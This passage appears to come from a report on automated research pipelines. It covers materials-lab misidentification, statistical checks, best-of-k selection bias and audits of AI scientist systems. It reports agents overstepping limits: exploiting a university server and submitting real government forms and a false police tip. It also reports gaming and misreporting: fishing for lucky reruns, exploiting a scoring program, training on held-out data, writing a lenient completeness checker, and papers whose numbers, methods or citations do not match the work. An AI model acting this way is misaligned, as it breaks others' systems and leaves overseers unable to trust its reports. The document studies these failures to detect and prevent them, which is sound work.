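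The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. The software compares the resulting peaks with those expected from known or predicted crystals. In a crystal with two metals, each metal may have its own positions (an ordered structure), or the two may share positions at random (a disordered one). Both structures can have the same underlying framework, so their strongest peaks nearly coincide. The difference may appear only in a few weak peaks that are easily lost in the noise.

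Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argued that this had happened on a large scale. They found that in two thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the computer had predicted.

The A-Lab team corrected its paper in January 2026 (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. After reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

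The correction supports the claim that the laboratory could choose recipes and carry them out, but drops the stronger claim that it discovered 41 materials unknown to science. Independent reviewers assessed the reanalysis, but it used the same kind of evidence as the original, and the correction describes the four doubtful cases as inconclusive "from XRD [X-ray diffraction] alone". *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends independent measurements of another kind for ambiguous patterns. Neutron diffraction, for example, can often distinguish two metals that scatter X-rays almost equally.

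A-Lab now has better software and more human checking. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Fei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how pairs of powders react, started with 1,035 samples. The robots could not recover 26 as powder, and the team excluded nine because the X-ray analysis was poor, which left 1,000. Software called *Dara* (2025) proposed several mixtures for each X-ray pattern and ranked them by how well they fit. Human experts then confirmed the identification or repeated the analysis by hand.

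*The Precursor Genome* (2026), which describes the data from the same experiments, adds that the laboratory flagged scans for a new measurement when the signal was weak. The experts also gave each analysis a quality score. They still could not reliably identify a small fraction of the candidate materials, partly because the reference databases do not include every compound.

An incomplete database causes a problem similar to the one with the Hubble constant. The software calculates how much of each candidate material would best explain the diffraction pattern, and the percentages for those candidates always add up to 100. If the real product is not among them, the software assigns its share to other candidates. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 syntheses, reports a typical result of 91.4% intended compound and 5.5% and 3.1% of two by-products. In that study,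 a diffraction specialist checked every result and tried alternative explanations of the pattern.

Physical failures also affect how success rates are calculated. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), eight of 24 samples stuck to their crucibles, so the team could measure only 16. Eight successes would then be 50% of the measured samples but 33% of the attempts. A laboratory should report how many samples it attempted, how many it measured and how many identifications an expert confirmed.

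### Tool permissions

Agents are good at repairing code because they retry until something works, but this habit can do harm when the tool belongs to someone else. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a series of unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool for an ordinary research task. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands on the server. It then completed the calculation there.

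The agent's numbers may have been correct. The trace log would have shown that it had broken into a computer to get them, whereas a check of the numbers alone would not.

In other cases, the instructions did not cover the situation. A model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while doing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The company has since moved some tests offline and restricted what its web tools can do, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

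A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and have software block everything else. The cherry-tree agent needs to read the raw files, write to one folder and download from two or three weather archives, but it does not need to submit forms. In a laboratory, a furnace's controller should enforce the maximum temperature, because an agent can forget or misread a limit in its prompt. When a permitted tool fails, the agent should report the failure and stop.

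### Checking a computation

A silent failure becomes visible if a script tests the result and stops the pipeline when the test fails. For the cherry-tree study, the tests might look like this:

| Check | What the script does |
|---|---|
| Known answer | Runs the analysis on invented data in which trees flower exactly 4 days earlier per degree, and expects 4 |
| Units | Rejects a March average of 45 in a column marked Celsius |
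| Limiting case | Shuffles the temperatures among the years, and expects an effect close to zero |
| Row count | Expects one row per city and year before and after joining two tables |
| Alternative specifications | Runs every reasonable way of averaging spring temperature, and reports the range |

A test with a known answer has to run the part of the code that might be wrong. In the CAMB task, a test at ℓ = 800 would have made the error obvious, but a test at ℓ = 2 would have missed it. In the cherry study, the invented temperatures should vary at random from year to year. If they rose steadily, the code could match each flowering date with the wrong year and still return 4.

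Units matter even when the arithmetic is right. Several of the Moorfields agent's runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, which appears to show a much weaker effect than the published 1.434. The agent had calculated the effect of one letter on an eye chart, while the original study had used five letters. The two results agree, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44. A units check would have helped explain the difference, but it would not have found the eyes missing in seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan.

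When an estimate depends on a prior, a useful check is to shift the prior and run the analysis again. If the allowed range for the Hubble constant changes from 50–90 to 60–100 and the estimate moves from 70 to 80, the data had no effect on the estimate. This test would not expose an assumption built into the data, such as the assumed brightness in the supernova table, so someone who knows how the table was made has to look for it.

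Alternative specifications need to be listed before the first run, as in the study of the Milky Way's old stars. The range from 2.16 to 3.53 is then part of the result. If an expert can rule out some choices, for instance because the parallax correction is clearly necessary, the range narrows for a stated reason.

The expected answers for tests should come from a person, a publication or a separate program, since tests written by the agent may repeat its mistakes. An agent may also respond to a failed test by changing the test or hard-coding the answer. The test files should therefore be kept in a folder the agent cannot edit, and a few tests should stay hidden from it until the code is finished.

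## Choosing benchmarks, metrics and runs

A research report can mislead even when every number in it is correct, if the pipeline tried many runs, datasets or metrics and kept only those that gave flattering results. A units check or a known-answer test will not reveal this selection, because each run computed what it should have.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a method for classifying images has a true accuracy of 80%, and chance makes its measured score vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. An agent runs it ten times and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *k* runs will on average be

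*μ* + *c*ₖ*σ*

where *c*ₖ depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs | *c*ₖ | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5% |

An agent that runs a method ten times and reports only the best score can make the method look better than it is. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run has about a 16% chance of scoring above 81%, while the best of ten has an 82% chance. If an identical rival method gets only one run, the agent's method will look about 1.5 points better on average.

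A separate final test removes this bias. Researchers usually divide their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing among versions, and a test set for one last measurement. The chosen version's luck on the validation set does not carry over to new examples, so it scores 80% on the test set on average. With 1,600 test examples, a single score still has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600), or one percentage point, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high.

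Some of the variation between runs may be real, since each run can produce a different model. If *τ*² is the variance of the models' true accuracies and *ν*² is the variance due to luck, only the fraction *τ*² / (*τ*² + *ν*²) of the winner's lead will survive the final test:

| Variation between runs | Best of ten on validation | Same model on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| All luck | 81.5% | 80.0% |
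| Half luck, half real | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| All real | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Picking the best of several runs can therefore be a sensible way to get a good model, but the best run's score describes the method poorly, because someone who runs it once should expect 80%.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured both effects in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). In 312 runs, coding agents improved a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Agents could test their work on 100,000 flights, and a million others stayed hidden. Among attempts that followed the rules, keeping the best of three as judged on the visible flights raised the median score on the hidden flights by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Nearly all of this gain was real, because the standard deviation between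 runs was about 0.0107 and the scoring noise was only about 0.0005.

The same variation made it hard to compare agents. When two agents used the same model and each had three runs, the weaker one came out ahead in 28–44% of the possible comparisons.

The hidden flights were from the same year as the visible ones. On flights from the following year, the programs' gain over the starting code was only a third as large. A final test can correct for choosing a result that scored well by luck, yet still overstate how well that result will hold up on other data.

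### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) investigated how automated systems choose benchmarks, metrics and runs. They tested Agent Laboratory, an open-source pipeline that can work with or without human feedback, and the second version of The AI Scientist.

The team invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, because well-known benchmarks were unsuitable. A language model was probably trained on those, so it might score well from memory or choose a dataset because it is popular. Each example in the new task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the team wrote the rules, it could control the difficulty and knew the highest score an honest method could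 be expected to reach.

**Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. The datasets had random names and appeared in random order, each with a supposed best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist named its choices in 350 of 1,000 trials, and 47% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the previous scores, that share was 18%, about what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the trials where it made a choice. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so neither could have picked datasets because its own method had done well on them.

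To check whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist trained on the test data, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers. Neither system trained on the test data in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or its own data in five runs, and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Its papers did not mention the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too.

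**Reporting the flattering metric.** The team defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ *c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The other measure counts colours instead. The team made one measure look worse than the other by flipping labels only among sequences with all four shapes, or all four colours. Neither system consistently chose the measure that looked better. Agent Laboratory was affected by the order of the instructions, and reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where it came first. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs, substituting others such as training loss.

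**Selecting experiments by test score.** Both systems use a language model to judge finished experiments and decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this component five experiments ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. Each system made 200 choices in each condition:

| Experiment chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
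|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist: best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist: worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. A human researcher might also distrust an experiment with a high validation score and a poor test score. But a test score used to pick the winner becomes a second validation score, and the bias from picking the best of ten returns.

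The study used 2025 models and covered only machine learning. Its most lasting finding is that a better model does not remove the bias if the scaffold still shows the model the test scores before it chooses.

### Detecting the pitfalls from a paper and from its logs

Someone who reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice these faults. To test how well they can be detected, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each type of fault, half with it and half without. They planted faults by hand where the systems had produced too few. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, trace logs and code.

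| Pitfall | Accuracy from the paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

Guessing would give 50%. A stronger model might do better with the logs, but it could not find discarded runs in a paper that doesn't mention them. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

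A flag from this detector is a reason for a person to check the part of the log the model points to, but the 74% figure does not justify rejecting a paper on the flag alone. With the logs and code, the detector caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, 1,000 papers would produce about 78 correct flags and 270 false ones. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones.

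### Selective reporting by newer agents

Stronger models have not solved the problem. In InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test, agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with a recent method developed by people, which the agents had not seen and in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

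Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress, and kept the lucky results. Fable wrote in its transcript that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and compared the methods at similar training times. Fable's technique brought no improvement.

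*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates the average score more than choosing the single run with the best average. Suppose there are ten runs on four datasets, and scores on each dataset vary independently with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the best run raises the average by about 0.8 points, while choosing the best result for each dataset raises it by about 1.5, and those four results may not all come from the same model.

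Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned the human method from their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, which its write-up did not mention, and neither model matched the original. Owen and Bye do not determine whether the misleading reports came from intent, confusion or incoherence. The evaluation has so far used only one human innovation, so it cannot show how often agents produce such reports.

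Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined more runs in less detail. In 119 runs on 12 tasks, such as chip design and language-model training, they used a language model and fixed rules to compare what agents wrote with what the agents had run. Only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. Deliberate rule-breaking seems to have been rarer. Violations include choosing a random seed (the number that starts a run's random choices) by its score. A run with *k* violations gets 1 / (1 + *k*) points. On the model-training tasks, each model averaged between 0.77 and 0.96, and one violation in 12 runs would produce the highest figure.

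Selection also affects research that tests hypotheses. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and many fields treat 0.05 as the threshold for significance. At that threshold, twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tried to induce selective reporting by telling two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. Their estimates hardly moved. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. For the first agent, the instruction mainly affected its written verdicts, and in one run it loosened the threshold to accept a *p*-value of 0.10.

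This restraint is encouraging, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that it gives no statistical guarantee. The paper proposes rerunning the agent to measure its tendency to select results, then adjusting the *p*-value accordingly. This is hardly possible with a human researcher, who cannot forget the first analysis and start over.

### Exploiting the scoring program

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the program that measures it. The research company Fulcrum asked three models to shorten the time needed to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the good idea of training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. The scoring program measured an improvement of 22.0% over the previous record. The figure was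 7.6% after an audit removed the tricks that exploited the program and the solution was rerun 200 times.

One trick was to do part of the work before the timer started. Another was to let the processor rest for 60 seconds so that it would run faster during the timed section. A third amounted to picking the best of many runs. The scoring program averaged all trials of identical code, so resubmitting the same file could not set a new record by luck. But Fable made copies with trivial differences, which it called "risk-free lottery tickets". Each copy counted as a new entry and might run on a faster machine.

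The instructions contributed to this. In many runs Fable tried to stop after finishing what it treated as the real work, but the scaffold prompted it to keep improving until the budget ran out. The tricks often began right after that message. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also tried to change what the program measured, though less persistently.

In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the data rules. Five trained on labelled flights that were meant only for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Only about 3% of all runs broke a rule, but someone who picked ten runs at random and kept the one with the highest score would end up with one that broke a rule about 20% of the time.

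Hiding the final test data did not prevent this. None of the ten runs had seen the hidden flights, and the extra training data may have made some programs better at predicting them. A pipeline therefore has to check whether a run followed the rules before comparing scores. Clear instructions also help. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which agents exploited a visible score in 403 runs, and explicitly telling them not to use the public answers mostly stopped them.

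### Fixing the rules before the runs

A person should settle the following points before the agent sees any results:

1. **Data and baseline.** Name the datasets and say why they suit the question. If there are too many to use, draw them at random within each level of difficulty. Give the baseline as many runs and as much tuning as the new method.
2. **Metric.** Name one main measure and define it exactly. The agent may report others as well, but may not replace it.
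3. **Stopping rule.** Set a number of runs or a budget, and let the agent stop early if it has nothing useful left to try. Do not let it stop when it likes the score. An agent that continues until a run passes 81% will always report more than 81%, and with the method above it would need only about six runs on average.
4. **Final test.** Keep the answers on a machine the agent cannot reach. After the agent has handed over its chosen version, a separate program scores it once and sends the result to the person in charge, not back to the agent.
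5. **Rule check.** Reject runs that broke the data rules before ranking the rest. A script can score the same example alone and in a batch, for instance, and flag the program if the prediction changes.
6. **Run record.** Have the scaffold log every run automatically, including crashes and abandoned attempts. The report should give the number of runs, the average and the spread, as well as the chosen result.

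Reporting a best score is acceptable if readers know how it was obtained. The benchmark paper *InnoGym* (2025) states that its scores are the best of three runs. A reader who also knows the spread can subtract about 0.85 standard deviations from a score to estimate the average. The run record is also needed at the writing stage, because without it a draft can present a validation score as the final one.

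Reusing a test set to choose between runs biases the results, and the bias can account for a whole finding when there are only a few hundred examples and the effects are no larger than the scoring noise. Many research questions are like this. The usual objection to locking the test set away is that reusing it does little harm, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite evidence that the bias was small in large machine-learning competitions. In their own study, choosing the winners on the hidden flights would have made almost no difference, but they had a million hidden flights and the runs differed by far more than the scoring noise.

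### When the plan has to change

Early in a project, nobody may know which measure or dataset is right, so a fixed plan can do harm. If the cherry-tree agent discovers that frost damage distorts the flowering dates in some cities, it should change the analysis. The agents in the shadow evaluations did poorly partly because they rarely went back to try a new approach. But flexibility can also cause problems. David Africa, a reviewer in those evaluations, complained that one agent's results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", as quoted in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

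The practical solution is to explore freely on one part of the data, log every attempt, then freeze the analysis and test it on the rest. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka labelled each finding as planned, exploratory or added later, and their results show why the label is useful. In the planned comparison, a larger model improved the scores. Looking further, they noticed that one agent, pi, gained more than twice as much from the larger model as the other two did. That difference was statistically significant on the original flights. On flights from the following year, the larger model still had an advantage, but pi's extra gain was no longer distinguishable from chance.

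Holding data back from a small dataset can make the main estimate noticeably less precise, as it would if a researcher with flowering records from only 30 cities set ten aside. The researcher could instead use all 30, call the result exploratory and report every analysis the agent tried. They could then freeze the analysis and use it to predict next spring's flowering dates, which no agent can have seen.

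## Turning results into a written report

After the experiments, a pipeline often gives the writing model a results table and a short summary, without the code or logs. The model has to write several thousand words about what happened from these alone, which is how The AI Scientist came to name the wrong graphics processors.

Suppose the cherry-tree agent first tries its method on Kyoto alone and finds that trees flower 4 days earlier per degree. The summary leaves out "in Kyoto", and the draft presents the figure as a result for every city. The agent later fixes a bug and reruns the analysis, which now gives 3.6 days. The table changes, but the abstract still has the old number.

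### Pilot results and broad claims

In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe runs of their own research system, Sibyl, in which pilot results became general claims and drafts contained out-of-date numbers. In one project, the draft scored well for its writing even though some result files were duplicates, the feature counts did not match and an important control experiment was missing.

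Their remedy is to give every result a status. From lowest to highest, the statuses are finished run, pilot signal, evidence ready for analysis, evidence ready for a paper, and audited claim. The scaffold limits what the writing model may state at each level. When a method for classifying small images looked promising in a pilot, Sibyl held back the general claims because the larger experiments had not been run yet. The evidence for this approach comes from the team's own records, with no comparison against other systems, so it doesn't show how many errors the rule prevents.

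Interpretation is a weak point even when every sentence has a source. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, explores a dataset for up to 12 hours and reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. After each cycle of work, it stores summaries of what its agents found and uses them to plan the next cycle. Every statement in its final reports cites a paper or a notebook of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports by redoing the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the sources Kosmos cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

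| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A synthesis statement interprets the data using the literature. If it relies on one statement about the data and one about the literature, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from errors in those underlying statements. The study's sample of 19 statements is too small to show whether the interpretation adds further errors.

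One Kosmos run suggests that a sentence in a report can cite a correct calculation that does not support it. The system analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates of how much the top 15 chemicals had changed were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. It concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out that they were making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot rule out the making of new nucleotides, because they show amounts at a single moment and not rates.

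### 135 papers on open problems

A larger test covered whole papers. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, on topics including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some require a better method, while others involve finding the limits of an existing one, such as how much hardware noise a quantum calculation can tolerate before its output fails.

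The scientists also set the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. A language model turned these into a detailed specification and a marking scheme, and the scientists then made 112 edits. For example, one draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the scientists changed this to at least four of the five, with no more than half the usual number of measurements.

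Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper, the code behind it and the logs. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the scaffold restarted it up to five times. A model judge then graded every submission on three conditions:

- **Integrity.** The paper has to match the work behind it. For instance, the agent must have written its plan before the main runs, and the numbers must appear in the logs.
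- **Completeness.** The required files and records have to be there.
- **Sufficiency.** The work has to reach the standard that the scientist set.

The first condition is an integrity check, which tests whether a report matches the work behind it, regardless of whether the work is good science. The agents could read all the requirements in advance.

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. Only one was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard, so none met all three conditions. The table shows the results by agent. The middle column shows the number of papers that met every integrity requirement, and the other two columns show the share of individual requirements met.

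| Agent | Integrity requirements met | Papers passing the integrity check | Scientific and file requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 of 15 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 of 15 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 of 15 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 0 of 15 | 53% |
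| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 0 of 15 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 0 of 15 | 44% |

A paper fails if it misses a single requirement, so the zeros are less surprising than they look. An agent that meets each of twelve independent requirements 65% of the time will meet all twelve in fewer than one paper in a hundred. But even when Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90% of the integrity requirements, the bottom six agents still had no passing papers, while GPT-6 Astra rose to 13 of 15 and the other two to nine each.

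The completeness result is worse because most submissions lacked some required record, such as a log for each training run, though a paper can be sound without one. The sufficiency result is better at the 90% level, where GPT-6 Astra passes on four papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each, and Claude Fable 5 on two.

The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code or planned procedure. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 described work the agent had never done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Lee and colleagues call a paper that passes the check "honest", but the check cannot establish intent. A paper fails for a number copied from an old table just as it does for an invented one.

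How often these faults occur depends on the model. None of GPT-6 Astra's papers had a mismatch with its code or a number that contradicted the evidence, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so there is some doubt about the size of its lead. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 5. Even so, four of the best agent's 15 papers failed, and a reader given one of the 15 could not have told from the prose whether it had failed.

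### What the agents' logs show

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions from an earlier set of 105. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution when it could have tried again. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

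A completeness check can miss planned experiments if it takes its list of expected runs from the script that launched them. In one logged case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list from that script, and it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Later reviews relied on the checker, so the gap was still there at the end. A checker that used the original plan would have found the missing experiments.

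GPT-5.6 Sol reported its failure more honestly, according to its log. On a materials problem, its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but did worse than the baseline when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent reported that it had also missed its target for data efficiency and did worse than the baseline on three further metals. The agent then based the paper on these results. The paper would not mislead readers, but the scientist still lacked the working method they had asked for.

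Longer runs did not produce better results. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours per paper and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9 hours. Comparisons between agents mostly show that the slow ones were also weak, but Lee and colleagues also found no link between run time and quality among runs of the same agent.

### Five systems and four checks

*Into the Unknown* shows how often papers and records disagree. *ScientistOne*, a Google study (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), explains more of the causes because it compares systems that pass information to the writing stage in different ways. Five systems each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing problems, such as copying data between cloud providers at the lowest cost. All five used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four were existing open-source systems, and the fifth was the team's own, also called ScientistOne.

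The audit applied four checks to the 75 papers:

1. Rerun the submitted program and compare its score with the one in the paper.
2. Look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
3. Look up every reference in scholarly databases.
4. Compare the method section with the code. Leaving out details is acceptable, and only a fundamentally different algorithm counts as a mismatch.

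| System | Score reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | References not found | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

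The first column has only 12 papers per system because the score on one problem depends on the speed of the computer.

### How each failure entered

The AI Scientist reported wrong scores largely because its writing model could take them from any stage of the work. The system works in four stages, the last of which is ablation, and the writing model received summaries of all four. In one case the selected program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation run with one component removed. Meng and colleagues traced four of the system's seven failures to this cause. They describe the writing model as choosing the most favourable number, though in one of the four papers the score it used was worse than the correct one.

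AutoResearchClaw divides the work into 23 stages. It writes code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23, but the two phases share no description of the method. The model that writes the paper is given data about the experiments but not the program's logic, so it makes up an algorithm to fit the data.

One of its papers describes a transaction scheduler called STAR, with a compact encoding for detecting conflicts and a quick cost estimate that avoids running the full simulator. The code instead uses ordinary Python sets and runs the full simulator every time. The reported score of 3,311 was about 3% above the rerun's average of 3,214, so someone who checked only the score would have found little wrong.

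Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The system had computed its own measure and presented it as the official one. The baseline scored 1,537,927.99, so the apparent improvement was about 0.005%. The paper read as coherent because it defined its measure and compared the two methods consistently. In less serious failures, five of the system's 15 programs crashed in the rerun because they needed helper files that existed only in the original folder.

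More than a fifth of DeepScientist's references matched no real publication. The model wrote them from memory, although the agent was instructed to look up citations and had the tools to do so. The logs of all 15 writing phases contain no lookups. AI-Researcher also wrote references from memory, and about a tenth of them matched no real publication. The AI Scientist and ScientistOne took theirs from database records, and all of those references were real. Since all the systems used the same model, the difference is good evidence for making retrieval a fixed step in the software rather than an instruction the model can skip.

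But retrieval does not protect against a bad record. AutoResearchClaw's three failed references were a single reference repeated in three papers. Its developers had compiled a file of classic papers by hand, and one entry gave the wrong title, "SGD with Momentum", for a real 2013 paper by Sutskever and colleagues. The software added this entry automatically whenever a topic involved optimisation.

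Small differences between reported and rerun scores also tended to make results look better. Across the whole audit, 13 papers gave a wrong value for the right measure, and nine of those values were within 5% of the rerun. Random variation between runs could explain any one of the nine, but all nine were in the favorable direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if both directions were equally likely. Selective reporting of lucky runs would produce this pattern.

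### Evidence tags and the claim verifier

ScientistOne follows a standard that its designers call Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must lead back through recorded steps to a source. The standard covers four kinds of claim. In the cherry study they might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | Required support |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "An earlier study found 5 days per degree" | The study exists, and its content fits the description |
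| Number | "Trees flowered 3.6 days earlier per degree" | A recorded output, such as a line in a log |
| Method | "We averaged March temperatures" | The code that does it |
| Conclusion | "The effect is stronger in cold cities" | The numbers and methods behind it, with reasoning that a reader can check |

Before writing the paper, the system writes an outline and tags each factual claim with a pointer to a particular log line, score file, reference or ablation result. A conventional program then checks that every tagged item exists and that the main score matches the recorded one. A language model looks for problems a program cannot detect, such as contradictions, exaggeration and unfair baselines. In another call, the model rewrites the outline, removing or softening unsupported claims. This can happen twice, and if too few claims have support by then, the run stops without producing a draft.

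The writing model drafts each section from the checked outline and the verified numbers. It may still introduce errors when paraphrasing, so a claim verifier checks the finished text. The verifier compares each number with the log lines identified in its tag, allowing for differences in units. For citations, a language model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. For descriptions of methods, the verifier measures how much the wording overlaps with the relevant part of the experiment log. The system then corrects or deletes the flagged sentences and removes the tags.

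In the 15 papers, the verifier matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to their log lines. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and Meng and colleagues found at most four real mismatches among them.

The matching rule is loose, though, accepting any number within 5% of the logged one. A draft that reports 83% accuracy will pass when the log has 80%, and many research papers are about improvements smaller than that. A matching number can also belong to the wrong experiment.

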